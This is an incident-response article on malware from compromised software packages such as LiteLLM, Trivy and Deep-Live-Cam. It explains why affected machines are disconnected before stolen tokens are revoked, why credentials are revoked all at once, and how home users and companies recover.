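Suppose a search finds traces on 80 percent of the machines where the malware ran. If *p* is the chance that it ran, judged before the search, the chance after a clean search is

0.2*p* ÷ (0.2*p* + 1 − *p*)

If somebody installed LiteLLM 1.82.8 and has used Python since, the malware almost certainly ran. With *p* at 99 percent, a clean search lowers the chance only to about 95 percent. If they installed version 1.82.7 and almost certainly never used its proxy, *p* might be 5 percent, and a clean search lowers it to about 1 percent. The 80 percent is invented, but with any realistic value, the search result in the first case matters much less than the installation history.

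Traces can disappear or be missed. The operator of XWORM, one of UNC6032's programs, can order it to delete itself. Many Linux systems empty the `/tmp` folder when they restart, which would remove two of the LiteLLM traces. A search by file hash can also miss the malware if it uses the wrong hash. SafeDep published hashes for both the encoded and decoded forms of the Deep-Live-Cam malware, but the decoded program's hash does not match the encoded script on a victim's disk.

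Deep-Live-Cam's loader and the LiteLLM service could both fetch new code, so attackers may also have delivered code that nobody has described. Datadog Security Labs therefore tells owners to look for suspicious activity as well as the listed files.

### Disconnect first

The order of the steps in a response matters because some malware reacts when its victim revokes a stolen credential. Infinum's *When Revoking a Token Wipes a Machine* describes a program installed by the May 2026 worm. The program queried GitHub every 60 seconds, for up to 24 hours, to check whether the stolen token still worked. If the owner revoked the token during that time, the program deleted everything in the user's home folder.

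The program in the August worm ran a command that the attackers supplied and could change remotely, so Marinho could not say what it would do. Mishcon de Reya reports that the malicious Tensorlake package from October could also wipe the home folder in some circumstances.

Disconnecting the machine prevents this. The August program ran its command only when GitHub replied that the token was invalid, and a disconnected computer receives no reply. Disconnecting it also stops further theft and keeps new instructions from arriving. This could fail against malware designed to react to a lost connection, but none of these reports describes such malware.

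For a computer on which malicious code has probably run, the response is:

1. **Disconnect it.** Unplug the network cable and turn off Wi-Fi, but leave the computer on, because some evidence exists only in its memory.
2. **Preserve evidence.** Record the running programs, startup entries and installed packages, and copy the suspicious files without opening them. A company may also copy the memory and the whole disk. XWORM can spread to USB drives, so any drive used for this needs careful handling afterwards.
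3. **Revoke the credentials from a clean machine.** XWORM records keystrokes, so a new password typed on the infected computer could go straight to the thief. The owner should also end all open sessions.
4. **Rebuild.** Erase the disk, reinstall the operating system and programs from trusted sources, and restore only documents that the owner needs. Saved environments and project settings could bring the malware back.

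Sources disagree about whether to revoke keys before or after removing the malware. LiteLLM's notice for the March attack told users to change all secrets first and then look for the malicious file. Nobody has reported that the March malware checked whether keys had been revoked, so this advice was reasonable for that case. Marinho recommends removing the malware before revoking anything, but delay gives the thief more time to use the keys.

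By Marinho's own reasoning, revoking the token cannot trigger the program on a computer that is offline. A team that is certain it has disconnected every infected machine can therefore revoke the token at once and clean up later. If it isn't certain, cleaning first is safer, because another infected machine may be monitoring the same token. In either case, nobody should reconnect a machine before removing the malware, because the program could then detect that the token has stopped working.

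### Why Aqua had to respond three times

Revoking only some credentials can let attackers back in. In its first response to an attack, Aqua Security, the maker of Trivy, replaced its credentials over several days at the beginning of March 2026, but some old ones kept working, and the attackers returned on March 19.

Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* quotes Aqua's explanation that the attackers could have used a token that was still valid to steal the replacement tokens. Suppose an attacker holds tokens A and B, and B can read the build system's stored secrets. On Monday, the staff replace A and save the new version in the build system, and the attacker uses B to copy it. When the staff revoke B on Wednesday, the attacker still has the new A.

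Aqua Security is certain that the attackers kept access through credentials that were still valid, but says only that they could have captured new ones. In either case, Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* advises revoking all credentials at the same time, before issuing any replacements. This will interrupt builds and releases, which may be why companies are tempted to replace credentials one by one.

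Aqua's second attempt, after the March 19 attack, also failed. On March 22 the attackers published two more malicious Docker images and made internal repositories public. Aqua discovered this while bringing in Sygnia, an incident-response firm. On March 24 it was still revoking and replacing credentials.

The advice to disconnect first is consistent with Aqua's experience, because disconnecting a few computers takes minutes, whereas Aqua left some credentials valid for more than two weeks.

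### A home computer with browser passwords and a wallet

A home user can do most of this with a phone or a borrowed computer. The cryptocurrency wallet comes first, because nobody can revoke a wallet's private key. Changing the password does not help if a thief has already copied the key. After the attack on its packages, dYdX told users to disconnect affected machines and move their money to a new wallet from a clean system, according to The Hacker News. The new wallet needs a new recovery phrase, since the old phrase would recreate the stolen key.

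The next step is to change the password for the main email account, which a thief could use to reset the others, then the banking passwords and the rest of those saved in the browser. FROSTRIFT also looked for browser extensions that generate login codes. Anyone who used such an extension should set up two-factor authentication again so that the old codes stop working.

Deep-Live-Cam users can also test for the clipboard program while the computer is offline. They copy one of their own wallet addresses, wait a second, paste it into a text editor and compare every character. If the address has changed, malware is active. If it hasn't, the malware may still be there but not running, or may not replace addresses for that currency. Users should also check that any payments they have made since September 8 went to the addresses they intended.

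The clipboard program that SafeDep recovered did not steal passwords or wallet keys. A user who finds exactly those files, and keeps nothing valuable on the computer, could reasonably delete them and change the important passwords. If the computer holds a wallet or work accounts, reinstalling the operating system is worth the time, because the attacker could have supplied other code.

### An organization with cloud keys

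A company first has to stop its staff from acting on their own. Infinum, a software company, responded to the May worm by telling all its engineers not to revoke tokens or stop programs until it had checked their machines. It then used its device-management system to search every computer at once for the malware's files, which was faster than asking each person to look. The search found no infected computers, so the company never had to test the rest of its plan.

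If the affected process had a cloud key, the exposed credentials may include some that were never stored on the machine, because the process may have been able to fetch database passwords and other keys from a central store. Datadog Security Labs advises companies to list everything the process could reach, starting with credentials that can publish software, control builds, read shared secrets or create servers. Companies should revoke these credentials together, which Aqua did not do. They need to prepare replacements and warn the teams that depend on the credentials first.

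The company also has to rebuild its container images and build machines, because a clean laptop does not help if the next build uses an infected image. If an attacker could have used a stolen credential to change the company's own releases, staff need to check everything published since the theft, because customers may have installed the malware from those releases.
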